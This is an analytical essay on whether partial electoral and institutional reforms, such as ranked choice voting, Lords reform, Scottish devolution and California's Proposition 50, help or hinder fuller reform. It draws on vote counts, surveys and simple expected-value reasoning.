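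Most of the evidence doesn't show RCV leading to STV in the same place. Portland, Oregon, adopted RCV for its mayor and STV for its council in a single vote in 2022. *Longmont, CO votes to adopt ranked choice voting* (Buskey, 2026) reports that Longmont, Colorado, did the same in November 2026 with 56% in favour, and will first use both in 2029. Portland, Maine, is a better example of one reform following the other. It began using RCV for its mayor in 2011 and voted in 2022 to use STV whenever a contest fills more than one seat. Oregonians may also have been more open to STV because RCV had become familiar elsewhere, but this is much harder to test.

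Dowling (2025), in *Ranked Choice Voting May Be a Stepping Stone to Proportional Representation*, looked for an effect on opinion in a 2022 survey of 1,000 Americans. Among people with a view on both reforms, 71% of those who supported RCV also supported PR, against 15% of those who opposed RCV. Dowling concludes that RCV "uniquely" transfers into support for PR, but the other two reforms in the survey produced nearly the same pattern:

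| Reform | Its supporters who back PR | Its opponents who back PR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCV | 71% | 15% | 56 points |
| Nonpartisan redistricting | 61% | 7% | 54 points |
| National popular vote for president | 58% | 6% | 52 points |

Nobody would expect redistricting to teach people about PR, so the most likely explanation is that some people like electoral reform in general. The survey was also taken only once, so it can't show that anyone came to support PR after supporting RCV. Interviews with the same people before and after their city adopted RCV would be much better evidence. A reader commenting under Dowling's article says that the Canadian city of Lethbridge moved from AV to PR in the 1920s, but that AV has seldom led to PR.

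### Why Lee Drutman changed his mind

Lee Drutman, a political scientist at the think tank New America, began supporting ranked choice voting (RCV) in 2016. He preferred proportional representation but thought it was far off, and hoped RCV might be a "gateway drug" to larger reforms. In *How I updated my views on ranked choice voting*, he writes that he now sees RCV as "no longer a stepping-stone reform".

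New America helped commission 16 academic projects on campaigners' claims for RCV. Drutman expected the projects to confirm his view, and looked for flaws in them when they mostly found small effects. New parties were not forming under RCV. He also cites FairVote's estimate that the candidate with the most first preferences lost in only 6% of single-winner RCV races. If RCV rarely changes who wins, it will rarely give power to people who want further reform.

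This estimate probably understates RCV's effect, because the voting system can also influence who stands and how they campaign. Drutman accepts that reforms may take years to show results, but still recommends RCV for party primaries and nonpartisan local elections.

But Drutman has switched to a different partial reform, fusion voting, rather than holding out for PR. Under fusion voting, several parties can nominate the same candidate and voters choose which party's line to support, so a new party can attract votes without being a spoiler. Drutman thinks more parties would create more demand for PR. Under the accept-or-hold-out rule, reformers compare a partial reform only with refusing it. Reformers deciding where to spend their time also have to compare it with other partial reforms, and one with a small immediate benefit can be the best choice if it makes PR more likely.

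Richie Terrell and Richie reply that fusion is harder to win. Nearly every state has banned it, and they say minor parties in the states that use it rarely run their own candidates. New York has allowed fusion for more than a century and still elects its legislature by FPTP, so by Drutman's own test fusion has not done well there. In Drutman's favor, New York City used STV from 1937 to 1945 and had several parties at the time, but that system did not last.

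### How American cities won PR and lost it

In *Avoiding the PR Mistakes of the Past*, Santucci counts 22 American cities that used STV between 1915 and 1962, all but one of which repealed it. These cities had adopted what was supposed to be the full reform, so their history is a reason not to treat PR as permanent once it passes.

STV was itself a compromise. In 1913 Los Angeles voted on eight charter amendments that reformers had proposed, including one for open-list PR, in which a vote for a candidate also counts for the party's list. The PR amendment was the only one to fail, after the Los Angeles Times had associated it with socialism and government by parties. Reformers used this defeat to argue for STV, which needed no party lists and appealed to people who disliked parties.

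That made STV easier to adopt, but Santucci thinks it also made STV easier to repeal. Under STV a ballot can move from a losing candidate to a candidate of another party, which Santucci calls "vote leakage". Some voters see this as an advantage, but party leaders could lose a majority through it, or find that some of their councillors owed their seats to the other side's voters. Eventually both main parties had reasons to want STV repealed. It lasted 13.7 years on average in cities where reformers had formed a party to recruit candidates and guide voters' rankings, and 9.8 years elsewhere. Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the local reform party learned to run fewer candidates, never repealed it.

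Santucci therefore recommends party-list PR, arguing that "Reforms either work with a party system, or that system spits them out". The advice is sensible for a reform that has already passed, but reformers have to pass it first, and the only evidence from Los Angeles, a defeat in 1913, counts against party lists. One defeat that long ago is weak evidence, though, and neither Santucci nor FairVote can say how an American city would vote on party lists today.

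Santucci's earlier article, *Party Splits, Not Progressives*, suggests that splits in ruling parties brought PR to these cities. In at least 15 cases, people who had broken with the ruling party formed an alliance of convenience with local minority parties. The change in who held power came before PR, rather than after a smaller reform. A campaigner who accepted this account might spend less time teaching people to rank candidates and more time looking for a ruling party that is about to split.

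### Ballot measures up to November 2026

RCV has done far better in cities than in states. Oberstaedt and Buskey (2026) report in *Alaska approves ranked choice voting for third time in a row* that it has won 36 of its last 38 city ballot measures. Sumpter (2026) reports in *A big night for ranked choice voting* that in November 2026 it won in Longmont and in Irvine, California, and lost in Honolulu. Later that month, the council of Rockville, Maryland, voted unanimously for a change that should bring RCV there in 2031 (Mantell, 2026, *FairVote news update*). All four writers work for or with FairVote.

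Here are the main statewide votes since 2016:

| Year | State | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Maine | Adopt RCV | Passed |
| 2020 | Alaska | Adopt RCV and a top-four primary | Passed |
| 2020 | Massachusetts | Adopt RCV | Failed |
| 2022 | Nevada | Adopt RCV, in the first of two required votes | Passed |
| 2024 | Colorado, Idaho, Nevada and Oregon | Adopt RCV | Failed in all four |
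| 2024 | Missouri | Ban RCV | Passed |
| 2024 | Alaska | Repeal RCV and the top-four primary | Failed |
| 2026 | Alaska | Repeal RCV and the top-four primary | Failed |

Alaska is the best evidence that people can come to like a partial reform by using it. In 2024, a measure to repeal ranked-choice voting there failed by only 743 votes out of more than 320,000 (Alaska Lieutenant Governor's Office, *Lieutenant Governor Nancy Dahlstrom Announces Completion of Ballot Measure 2 Recount*, 2024). In 2026, 53.52% voted against repeal, a lead of 18,655 votes in the unofficial count of 13 November (Percival, *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*, 2026).

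The comparison is imperfect because both measures would also have ended the open primary, only the 2026 one would have repealed rules on disclosing political donations, and 2026 was a good year for Democrats. Oberstaedt and Buskey add that bipartisan coalitions have run both chambers of the legislature after all three elections under the new rules. Alaska had such coalitions before RCV too, so it is unclear how much the reform changed who governs. Alaska still elects one legislator per district. Maine still hasn't extended RCV to elections for governor, ten years after adopting it. Maine's highest court blocked the latest attempt, according to a hostile opinion column from Blaze Media.

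Elsewhere, campaigns for RCV may have turned opinion against electoral reform. IGPA's *Report Explores Partisan Preferences Toward Ranked Choice Voting* found that, across eight states and five municipalities, places with more Trump voters gave RCV less support. According to Ballotpedia's *Ohio becomes second state this year to ban ranked-choice voting* (2026), in March 2026 Ohio became the nineteenth state to ban RCV, and twelve of the earlier bans passed in 2024 and 2025. Ohio's law prohibits elections "using ranked choice voting or instant runoff voting", with an exception for cities' constitutional powers. Opponents can ban two systems at once when reformers present them as versions of the same thing, and the Ohio wording seems to cover STV as well.

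The spread of RCV may also have stalled. FairVote now counts 51 cities, counties and states that have adopted it, up from ten cities in 2016. But ABC News' *Voters rejected historic election reforms across the US* already put the number of cities and counties at about 50 in November 2024. The two counts may use different definitions.

Alan Durning of the Sightline Institute, a think tank in the Pacific Northwest, still thinks RCV and open primaries are the best way to reach PR. But in *Advancing proportional representation* (2026), he writes frankly about the defeats of 2024, which followed campaigns costing more than $100 million. He cites a confidential analysis of six states in which Harris voters were, on average, 45 percentage points more likely than Trump voters to support the reforms.

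Durning also identifies an obstacle to PR that years of experience with RCV wouldn't remove. State legislatures draw the districts for the US House, and since 2025 both parties have been redrawing them mid-decade for partisan advantage. California needs a two-thirds majority in its legislature to do this. Democrats hold 75% of the seats there, but would have only 58% if seats matched the state's 2024 presidential vote. PR would therefore have prevented them from responding to Republican redistricting in Texas. A Democratic legislator might prefer PR but still refuse to support it until Texas adopts it.

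### Few cases and no control group

These examples come mostly from English-speaking countries, and examples from elsewhere are more favourable to partial reform. Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany, Norway, Switzerland and Italy all elected members by majority vote with further rounds if necessary, a relative of AV, and this did not prevent them from adopting PR between 1899 and 1919. The further rounds may have helped by letting small parties survive, or these countries may have adopted PR because they already had several parties, some of which feared the growing socialist vote.

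The number of cases is also too small to give a useful estimate of *q*1. Of the five legislatures here that adopted AV for the chamber that chooses the government (Australia, British Columbia, Alberta, Manitoba and Fiji), none moved that whole chamber to PR through ordinary politics. But even if AV had a 45% chance of leading to PR each time, five failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). So the record is a reason to doubt that AV almost always leads to PR, but it is too short to distinguish a 5% chance from a 30% one. The evidence is weaker still because Alberta and Manitoba were neighbours that changed course at about the same time, so they hardly count as independent trials.

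Selection bias further weakens the evidence. New Zealand attracts attention because its reformers won, while campaigns that never reached a ballot are easy to overlook. Places that adopt RCV also tend to have more reformers already, so if they later adopt PR, the same people may have caused both changes. A fair test would compare places that narrowly adopted RCV with similar places that narrowly rejected it, and count how many in each group had PR twenty years later. American cities are the most promising place to try this, but RCV won 36 of the last 38 votes there, leaving only two defeats for comparison.

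## What happened when reformers held out for more?

In Britain, Australia and Chile, reformers who wanted a larger change voted against a smaller one, alongside people who wanted no change at all. The smaller change failed each time. A reformer might refuse a partial reform and wait for the full one because few places have moved from AV to PR.

Their votes mattered only if the proposal would have passed with their support. Moving one vote from No to Yes changes the margin by two, so a proposal that loses by three needs two people to switch.

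| Proposal | Result (for–against) | Opponents who needed to switch |
|---|---|---|
| House of Lords bill, 1969 | Withdrawn | About 18 MPs, on a motion to limit debate |
| Scottish Assembly, 1979 | 51.6%–48.4%, but short of a required 40% of the electorate | Nearly one No voter in four |
| Australian republic, 1999 | 45.1%–54.9% | One No voter in eleven nationally, and one in seven in Western Australia |
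| 80% elected House of Lords, 2003 | 281–284 | Two MPs |
| Customs union with the EU, 2019 | 273–276 | Two MPs |
| New Chilean constitution, 2022 | 38.1%–61.9% | One No voter in five |

In the two close Commons votes, even a tiny group of reformers who held out for more was enough to change the result. Whether such reformers also changed the referendum results depends on how many No voters wanted more reform, which the ballots don't show.

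### The House of Lords bill of 1969

In the 1960s most members of the House of Lords, Parliament's unelected second chamber, had inherited their seats. The Conservatives had a large majority there, and the Lords could delay most bills for a year. Harold Wilson's Labour government introduced a bill that would have ended hereditary peers' right to vote, given the government of the day more seats than the opposition, and cut the delay to six months.

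Michael Foot, a left-wing Labour MP who wanted to abolish the Lords, fought the bill together with Enoch Powell, a right-wing Conservative who liked the Lords as it was. In an amendment printed in Hansard (1969), Foot objected that the new House would keep "substantial power to frustrate the will of the elected representatives of the people". His ally John Mendelson argued that hereditary peers lacked the credibility to use their powers, but that more respectable peers would use them often. Buisseret and Bernhardt therefore cite the case as an example of refusing a small reform to keep a larger one possible.

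The bill passed its second reading, the vote on its general principle, by a majority of 150, with only 27 Labour MPs against. Its outnumbered opponents could still defeat it by using up time. According to Green (2019), in *The Parliament (No. 2) Bill*, the Commons got through five of the bill's twenty clauses in nearly nine days of detailed debate, and the government's chief whip expected to need another 24 days. Ending a debate required the votes of at least 100 MPs, often late at night, and too few Labour members cared enough to stay.

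The government could have proposed a timetable to limit the debate, but the chief whip thought it would lose that vote by 30 to 35. If he was right, about 18 opponents could have saved the bill by changing sides. One Labour MP estimated that 45 of his colleagues were firmly against it, so there were probably enough opponents to do this.

Not all of the 45 were holding out for abolition, though. Green argues that the filibuster succeeded only because most Labour MPs were unenthusiastic, and that many of them preferred to keep an indefensible House of Lords because it was unlikely to challenge the Commons.

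Wilson withdrew the bill on 17 April 1969. Hansard records that the Labour MP Willie Hamilton immediately asked him for "a very short, sharp Measure" to remove the Lords' powers, but the government never introduced one. The Cabinet had already considered and dropped such a bill, partly because it would have looked like a surrender to the rebels. An adviser had also warned that the Lords might retaliate against other government bills.

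No government actively considered reform again for several decades (Russell, *House of Lords reform*, 2023). The Lords can still delay most bills for about a year, twice as long as the 1969 bill would have allowed. In September 2025 MPs were still voting on whether to remove the last hereditary peers (Beyond the Vote, *House of Lords Reform*, 2025).

Foot could have known that abolition was unlikely. In June 1968 the Lords had enraged Labour by rejecting sanctions against the white-minority government in Southern Rhodesia. Hamilton proposed abolition a few days later, at about the best possible time, and still lost by 223 votes to 132.

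His worry about respectability was more reasonable. In 1999 another Labour government removed all but 92 of the hereditary peers. Russell (2010) finds in *A Stronger Second Chamber* that this seems to have strengthened the Lords, although many people had expected it to weaken them. An abolitionist could therefore defend a vote against the 1969 bill by arguing that a more confident second chamber was worse than a slow, embarrassed one. The argument that rejecting the bill would bring abolition nearer was much weaker, because abolition had little chance whether or not the bill passed.

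### The Lords votes of 2003

The 1999 reform was supposed to be the first of two stages. Dorey (2018), in *The Labour Party's long-standing lethargy over House of Lords reform*, reports that the left-wing Labour politician Tony Benn predicted that Tony Blair, the prime minister, would lose interest once most of the hereditary peers had gone. In February 2003 the government let MPs vote freely on what should come next, and each MP could support as many options as they liked.

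| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Lords | 172 | 390 |
| All members appointed | 245 | 323 |
| 60% elected | 253 | 316 |
| 80% elected | 281 | 284 |
| All members elected | 272 | 289 |

The Commons also rejected three options with fewer elected members, without counting the votes. The existing House was not one of the options, so it stayed in place without anybody having to vote for it.

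Some Labour abolitionists helped bring this about. Dorey reports that they voted for an appointed House because an elected one would have more legitimacy, which would weaken the case for abolition. George Howarth's motion for a single-chamber parliament had attracted 109 signatures, two of them later withdrawn (UK Parliament's *House Of Lords Abolition* (2003)). He voted against the 80% option, according to the roll call in TheyWorkForYou's *House of Lords Reform* (2003). It would have passed if he and one other opponent had supported it.

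Four Conservatives could also have changed the result. Liberal Democrats complained in UK Parliament's *Conservative Members And Lords Reform* (2003) that the four had supported both the 60% and the 100% options but not 80%, their own party's policy. Someone who simply wanted more elected members would have had no reason to leave out 80%. The four may have wanted to embarrass their leader, or may have made a mistake.

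It is less clear that winning would have achieved much. According to The Independent's *PM 'committed' to Lords reform after votes fiasco*, the vote was only advisory, and Blair, who preferred an appointed House, was relieved that MPs couldn't agree on an elected one. By December, ministers' main argument against elections was that the February votes had shown a lack of consensus, according to a motion in UK Parliament's *House Of Lords Reform* (2003). Two more votes for the 80% option would have made that argument harder to make.

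But ministers might well have found another argument. In March 2007 the Commons voted by 337 to 224 for a fully elected House of Lords, apparently with help from some MPs who disliked reform (New Law Journal's *MPs shock vote for reform*, 2007). Britain still has no elected second chamber. In 2012 the coalition government introduced a bill for an 80% elected House, but withdrew it after 91 Conservative MPs rebelled and Labour said it would oppose the timetable for debate.

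Russell concludes from this history that small reforms of the Lords occasionally succeed but large ones always fail, mostly because the government's own MPs disagree. Since 1900, small reforms have together removed the Lords' veto over most bills, admitted women, ended its role as the highest court and made it mostly appointed. This is a good reason to accept improvements that one values for themselves. It is less encouraging for somebody who cares only about having an elected chamber, because a law of 1911 promised a popularly chosen one and none of the small reforms since then has produced it.

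### The Brexit votes of 2019

The United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union in 2016, but by March 2019 the Commons had twice rejected the withdrawal agreement that Prime Minister Theresa May had negotiated. MPs then took control of the timetable and voted on alternatives. One was a permanent customs union, which would have avoided tariffs between Britain and the EU but required a common tariff on goods from elsewhere. Another was a referendum to confirm whatever deal Parliament approved.

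On 27 March MPs rejected the customs union by 271 votes to 265, in the corrected count, and the referendum by 295 to 268. On 1 April they rejected both again, but more narrowly, by 276 to 273 and 292 to 280. That day they also rejected Common Market 2.0, a plan to stay in the EU's single market as well as a customs union, by 282 to 261.

The Scottish National Party's 35 MPs abstained on the customs union. The Independent Group consisted of eleven former Labour and Conservative MPs who wanted another referendum, and most of them voted against it. Either group could have reversed the result. The SNP objected that a customs union alone would take Scotland out of the single market. Supporters of another referendum feared that the pressure for one would disappear once the Commons had agreed on a form of Brexit.

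An MP could vote for both motions, and if both had passed, Parliament would have been asking for a customs union and a referendum on it. Refusing to support the customs union therefore made sense only for an MP who thought that passing it would make a referendum much less likely, or that it was hardly better than the alternatives.

Suppose an MP values staying in the EU at 1, leaving with a customs union at 0.3 and leaving without one at 0. If the customs union fails, she expects a 50% chance of a referendum and a 55% chance that voters would then choose to stay. Both have to happen, so refusing the customs union gives her a 27.5% chance of staying, which is worth 0.275 to her. If accepting it would cut that chance to 5%, accepting is still worth 0.335, so she should vote for it.

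The vote was not binding on the government, but this doesn't change her answer. Suppose passing the motion has a one-in-four chance of leading to a customs union and otherwise changes nothing. Supporting it is then worth 0.29, still slightly more than 0.275. A colleague who values a customs union at only 0.1 should vote against the motion.

On 3 April MPs tied 310–310 on whether to hold a third round of votes, and the Speaker, following convention, cast the deciding vote against. May's talks with Labour failed and she resigned. Her successor, Boris Johnson, won a majority of 80 in the December election. He took Britain out of the EU the next month without a second referendum, and out of the customs union a year after the election.

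Nobody could have predicted in April that Johnson would win a majority. But on 27 March May had promised Conservative MPs that she would leave before the next stage of negotiations if they passed her deal, so MPs knew that another Conservative leader might soon be negotiating the future relationship with the EU. That leader would probably want a more distant relationship. This made refusing the customs union riskier, but it also made the customs union less valuable, because the new leader could have dropped it.

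### When politicians would rather keep the issue

Politicians have reasons to refuse a compromise that don't apply to ordinary voters. In *Strategic Disagreement*, a book about American politics, Gilmour describes politicians who prefer to disagree even when a deal is available. They worry that accepting part of what they want now will make it harder to get all of it later, which is the familiar argument for holding out. They also fear betraying loyal supporters and losing their advantage on an issue before the next election.

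A party with the more popular position on health care, for example, benefits from being able to attack its opponents on the issue. If it accepts a compromise, the policy improves, but the party loses this advantage because its opponents can claim some of the credit and voters may start to care about something else.

This adds a benefit to refusing in the accept-or-hold-out rule. The MP who valued supporting the customs union at 0.29 and refusing it at 0.275 would refuse if keeping the issue was worth more than 0.015 to her career or her party. Her constituents would get none of that benefit. When a politician says that a partial reform would delay the full one, constituents have reason to ask whether she would lose anything else by accepting it.

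The Independent Group had an obvious interest of this kind, since a second referendum was the main thing its members agreed on. That doesn't prove they were insincere, because people often form parties around causes they believe in. If they were protecting an electoral asset, it helped them little, since none of the eleven was still an MP after the December election.

The evidence about American legislators is better. For *Rejecting Compromise*, Anderson, Butler and Harbridge-Yong surveyed state legislators and city officials about proposals that moved policy part of the way towards what they wanted. Between 13% and 23% rejected such proposals. Those who thought their voters would punish them for compromising were more likely to reject the proposals, and they most feared voters in their own party's primaries.

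In the survey experiments, most voters, even in primaries, rewarded compromise. But about a third of a legislator's primary voters would punish her for a compromise they opposed. A legislator who casts many such votes can offend a different third each time, so her caution may be reasonable. The state legislators were also more willing to compromise when they imagined negotiating in private, which suggests that some refusals are meant for the people watching.

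Holding out for more can leave politicians with very little. In 2017 some conservative Republicans in Congress opposed bills that would have cut back the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, because the bills didn't repeal all of it. Congress later used a tax law to drop the requirement to buy insurance, but most of the act survived, even though Republicans controlled the presidency and both chambers.

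### The Australian republic

In November 1999 Australians voted on whether to replace the Queen and her representative, the governor-general, with a president chosen by a two-thirds majority of Parliament. A constitutional convention had supported this model the year before by 73 votes to 57, with 22 abstentions. Polls suggested that if Australia became a republic, more people wanted to elect the president themselves than have Parliament choose, but direct election wasn't on the ballot.

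Some republicans who wanted direct election, including the former independent MPs Phil Cleary and Ted Mack, campaigned for No. They called the proposal a "politicians' republic" and hoped that its defeat would lead to a better one. Monarchists used the same phrase. The proposal lost by 6,410,787 votes to 5,273,024.

A constitutional amendment also needs a majority in at least four of the six states. The republic lost in all six, though it came close in Victoria, with 49.8%. Its fourth-best result was 41.5%, in Western Australia, so to win a fourth state it needed about one in seven No voters there to switch. Direct election was popular enough that its supporters may well have made up a seventh of those No voters, though some of them presumably preferred the Queen to a president chosen by politicians, and so voted sincerely and gave up nothing by voting No.

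The others needed to believe that a second republican proposal would come soon and would pass. They had reason to doubt this, because Australians had approved only eight of the 42 constitutional amendments put to them before 1999. That record made direct election look unlikely after either a Yes or a No vote. The prime minister, John Howard, was also a monarchist and had no reason to offer another referendum.

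No government has held another referendum on a republic since. In 2022 the Australian Republic Movement proposed that parliaments choose a shortlist of candidates and voters elect the president from it. The republicans who had held out for more had therefore moved the campaign towards their position, which is a real achievement, but they had not moved the country. Anthony Albanese, a republican who became prime minister that year, appointed a minister to prepare for a republic. After voters rejected an Indigenous advisory body in a 2023 referendum, he abolished the post, and he later said he would not hold another referendum as prime minister.

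Direct-election republicans who expected a better offer within a few years were too optimistic even on the evidence available in 1999, because it was predictable that amending the constitution would be difficult. They could not have predicted that Howard would stay in office for eight more years or how the 2023 referendum would turn out.

### Chile's competing promises of reform

Chile's constitution dates from 1980, during Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship, although later governments have amended it heavily. After mass protests, 78% of voters in a 2020 referendum asked for a new one. An elected convention in which the left and independents were strong wrote a 388-article draft, and Chileans voted on it in September 2022.

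The ballot offered only the new text or the old constitution, but politicians on both sides promised further changes. The parties supporting the president, Gabriel Boric, agreed to amend the new text if it passed, and urged people to "approve to reform". Opponents on the centre and right answered with "reject to reform" and promised another attempt at a new constitution. A voter who wanted a more moderate text therefore had to decide which side was more likely to deliver it.

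The slogan "Reject to reform" had substance because, a few weeks before the vote, Congress had lowered the majority needed to amend the old constitution to four sevenths. This made change after a rejection easier and gave moderate voters a reason to raise their estimate of *q*0.

The new text lost by 7.9 million votes to 4.9 million. For it to pass, about 1.5 million No voters would have had to switch. Roughly 5.9 million people had asked for a new constitution in 2020, when turnout was much lower, so about a million of them did not vote for this one. Some may have changed their minds about having a new constitution, and others disliked the text. "Reject to reform" voters could have changed the result, but this is far from certain.

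The parties kept their promise of another attempt, agreeing on a new process in December 2022. In May 2023 Chileans elected a council to finish a draft prepared by experts. But the Republican Party, which had opposed replacing the 1980 constitution, won the most seats. Together with the rest of the right, it had enough votes to pass any change it wanted, and the council made the draft more conservative. In December 2023 voters rejected this draft too, by 55.8% to 44.2%.

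Most left-wing voters in 2023 thought the draft was worse than the old constitution, so *v* was negative for them and they voted No sincerely, not to hold out for more. The "reject to reform" voters of 2022 did hold out for more. They correctly predicted that there would be another draft, but *q*0 also depended on who would write it and whether voters would accept it. Boric ruled out a third attempt during his term, and Chile kept the 1980 constitution.

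The Republican victory would have been hard to predict in September 2022, though the party's leader, José Antonio Kast, had won 44% in the presidential run-off nine months earlier. Still, it was clear that a second attempt would need both another election and another referendum. Moderates who thought the 2022 text was worse than the old constitution lost nothing by rejecting it, but those who thought it was better gave up an improvement for a chance that needed several things to go right.

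### Scotland in 1979 and 1997

The assembly that Scottish voters considered in March 1979 would have had no power to raise taxes and could have made laws only on listed subjects. Its members would have been elected by first past the post. Parliament had also accepted an amendment from George Cunningham, a Labour MP who disliked the plan, that required 40% of the registered electorate to vote Yes. If fewer did, the government had to ask Parliament to repeal the law, so staying at home hurt the assembly as much as voting No.

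Lord Home, a former Conservative prime minister, urged people to vote No in the 1979 referendum on a Scottish assembly because he thought Scotland could get a better scheme, with tax powers and proportional representation. Yes won by 1,230,937 votes to 1,153,502, but the Yes vote was only 32.9% of the electorate, about 268,000 votes short of the required 40%. Home's argument may have persuaded some people, but to have caused the shortfall alone, it would have had to persuade nearly a quarter of all No voters or a fifth of those who didn't vote.

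The Conservatives won the general election two months later, and Parliament repealed the law without replacing it. This was foreseeable, because Margaret Thatcher, the party's leader, had ordered her MPs to vote against an earlier devolution bill in 1976, and Home could not make promises for her.

In September 1997, under a new Labour government, 74.3% of Scottish voters supported a parliament and 63.5% agreed that it should be able to vary income tax. The new parliament could make laws on everything not reserved to Westminster, and its electoral system was largely proportional. People who had followed Home's advice in 1979 got almost exactly what he had described, but they waited eighteen years for it.

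Whether this makes refusal a success depends on what the assembly would have become. Suppose a voter in 1979 valued the weak assembly at 0.5 and a strong parliament at 1, with a discount factor of 0.97 a year. Refusing the assembly, if a strong parliament was certain to open in 1999, was worth 0.54 to her, slightly more than the 0.5 from accepting an assembly that never changed. If the assembly would also have grown into a strong parliament by 1999, accepting it was worth 0.77.

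The Welsh assembly gained law-making powers twelve years after it opened, which suggests that weak assemblies can become stronger. But Thatcher's government abolished the Greater London Council in 1986 after years of conflict with it, and might have done the same to a Labour-controlled assembly in Edinburgh.

These figures assume that the voter knew in 1979 that a parliament was coming. If she had given it a 50% chance of opening by 1999, refusal would have been worth only 0.27. No voters who wanted more in 1979 got it more through luck than judgment, since the parliament owed a good deal to later events, including eighteen years of Conservative governments that most Scots had voted against, the unpopular poll tax, and a convention of parties, churches and unions that agreed on a detailed plan.

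### Are failures easier to remember?

Cases where reformers held out and failed are easier to remember than cases where they held out and won, because a failure has a date, a vote count and a text that might have become law, which make a good story. When reformers win, people remember the full reform and forget the smaller one they turned down.

Votes for women in Britain may be a case where holding out worked, though few people now think of it that way. In 1912 the Commons rejected the Conciliation Bill, which would have given the vote to about a million women, by 222 votes to 208. Some supporters of women's suffrage, notably David Lloyd George, had objected that the bill would mostly benefit propertied women, who might vote Conservative. Six years later Parliament gave the vote to more than eight million women. The First World War had intervened, so the bill's defeat may have had nothing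 to do with the larger reform.

The way writers frame a case also matters. Anderson and colleagues open their book with a 2000 bill to protect the San Rafael Swell, an area of desert and canyons in Utah. Environmental groups wanted stricter protection, called wilderness status, and their allies in Congress added amendments that led the sponsor to withdraw the bill. The book presents this as a cautionary tale because off-road vehicles and other uses continued to damage the land for almost twenty years. But in 2019 Congress passed wilderness protection for the area, so a writer who left out the damage could present the same case as a victory for persistence.

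It is harder to tell when reformers were wrong to accept a partial reform. If the full reform never follows, nobody can show when it would otherwise have passed. Had the 1969 bill become law, abolitionists might have blamed it for the survival of the Lords, but they could not have shown that abolition would have happened without it. A reformer who learns only from famous defeats will therefore hear more about the harm done by refusing partial reforms than by accepting them.

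Of these five institutions, only Scotland's has clearly undergone the larger change that the refusers wanted. But five cases are too few to show how often holding out works, as was true of the places that adopted AV, and Chile and Australia may vote again. A fairer count would cover every partial reform offered in some field over a century, including the forgotten ones. It would record how many reformers accepted or refused each one, and what they had twenty years later.

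## Can voting against one's own principle serve it?

Reformers sometimes have to decide whether a step away from their goal now will help them reach it later. In November 2025, for example, California voters, most of whom favour independent redistricting commissions, were asked to set aside the map their own commission had drawn.

### Texas, California and Proposition 50

American states normally redraw their districts for the US House once a decade, after the census. Where legislators draw the map, the party in power can gerrymander it, grouping voters to benefit itself. It might pack the other party's supporters into a few districts and spread the rest thinly across many. An independent commission draws the map in place of legislators. Californians created one in 2008, put it in charge of the congressional map in 2010, and barred it from favouring any party.

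In 2025 Republicans held the House by 220 seats to 215. President Trump asked Texas to redraw its congressional map early, and in August the state adopted one that Republicans hoped would win them five more seats. California's Democratic governor Gavin Newsom and the state legislature responded with Proposition 50, a constitutional amendment that replaced the commission's map with one meant to win Democrats five more.

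The new map applies through 2030, and the commission resumes its work in 2031, according to the California Secretary of State's *Prop 50*. The amendment also declares support for nonpartisan commissions nationwide, so a Yes vote endorsed such commissions while suspending the work of California's own. The amendment passed with 64.4% of the vote.

### How supporters of commissions voted

PPIC, a nonpartisan research institute in California, reports that 92% of voters in exit polls wanted independent commissions to draw districts, and 63% of them voted Yes. In PPIC's own survey a month earlier, 72% thought the commission had been mostly good for the state. Yes voters were more likely to think so than No voters, by 77% to 67%.

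The AP Voter Poll of more than 4,000 Californians found that two thirds opposed states redrawing their maps in response to other states' maps (Newsday, 2025). If that is right, at least three in ten voters opposed this kind of retaliation in general but voted for it anyway. About eight in ten Yes voters said the measure was necessary to counter Republican changes in other states, while only two in ten said they supported it because it was the best way to draw maps (OPB's *California voters approve new US House map to boost Democrats in 2026* (2025)).

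These voters may have been defending fair maps or may have cared more about helping the Democrats. Among people who disapproved of Trump, 92% voted Yes. Eric Schickler, a Berkeley political scientist quoted by California Globe before the vote, thought Democrats had succeeded in making the debate about Trump instead of nonpartisan redistricting. The polls can't separate the two motives, because both led to a Yes vote.

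### The case for retaliating

Common Cause, a group that campaigns for fair elections, helped create California's commission. In a letter to Newsom, California Common Cause (2025) refused to endorse partisan gerrymandering, even as a response to worse gerrymandering. But it said condemning every countermeasure would be "a call for unilateral political disarmament", and it described commissions as "a means to an end - not the end itself".

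The group therefore set conditions for not opposing a new map. The response had to be proportional to the threat, involve the public, avoid racial discrimination and expire after the 2030 census. The politicians behind it also had to endorse independent redistricting and a federal ban on partisan and mid-decade gerrymandering. Common Cause (2025) later decided that California met these conditions but Texas did not, and it took neither side on Proposition 50.

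Whether a Yes vote went against a voter's principle depends on the principle. If she wanted the House as a whole to reflect the national vote, five extra Democratic seats in California could offset five extra Republican seats in Texas, so *v* (what the option is worth in itself) might be positive. If she wanted every voter to live in a fairly drawn district, *v* was negative, because taking representatives away from Californian Republicans does nothing for Texan Democrats who lose theirs.

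The second kind of voter needed Proposition 50 to make a federal ban more likely. Suppose she put *v* at −0.1 and thought a ban had a 5% chance if the measure failed. By the accept-or-hold-out rule, she should have voted Yes only if passing the measure would raise that chance above about 13.6%, an increase of 8.6 percentage points.

A ban would have to pass Congress, and five seats might decide which party controls the House. If those seats had a one-in-five chance of deciding control, Democratic control would have to make a ban 43 percentage points more likely to justify her vote. That is hard to believe when the president wanted the gerrymanders. The prospect of a ban was a weak reason by itself to vote Yes, and the case for the measure rested mainly on its effect on the balance of the House.

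### The case against, and the time limit

Many who had built California's system opposed suspending it. Charles Munger Jr., a physicist who helped pass the original reforms, spent more than $30 million defending them, according to KRDO. Arnold Schwarzenegger, who was governor when voters created the commission, said, "Two wrongs don't make a right" (KEYT).

Three women who had taken turns chairing the first commission signed a rebuttal in the official voter guide, the California Secretary of State's *Argument in Favor of Proposition 50*. They wrote that "accelerating gerrymandering only adds fuel" to the fire. But Sara Sadhwani, a member of the next commission, signed a statement supporting Proposition 50, so even people with experience drawing fair maps disagreed about it.

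Opponents doubted that the change would be temporary. Schwarzenegger thought that temporary government programmes last longest. In the Fox News article *Newsom's backroom gerrymander gamble betrays voters and dismantles democracy*, a Republican state senator cited a tax increase and the Golden Gate Bridge toll as examples.

A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless somebody renews it, is meant to answer this objection. The old arrangement then returns by default. Because the time limit is in California's constitution, legislators who want to keep drawing the map after 2030 will have to win another statewide vote, while supporters of the commission only have to stop them. The time limit may also have helped the measure pass. PPIC thinks a proposal to end the commission permanently might have been much harder to pass.

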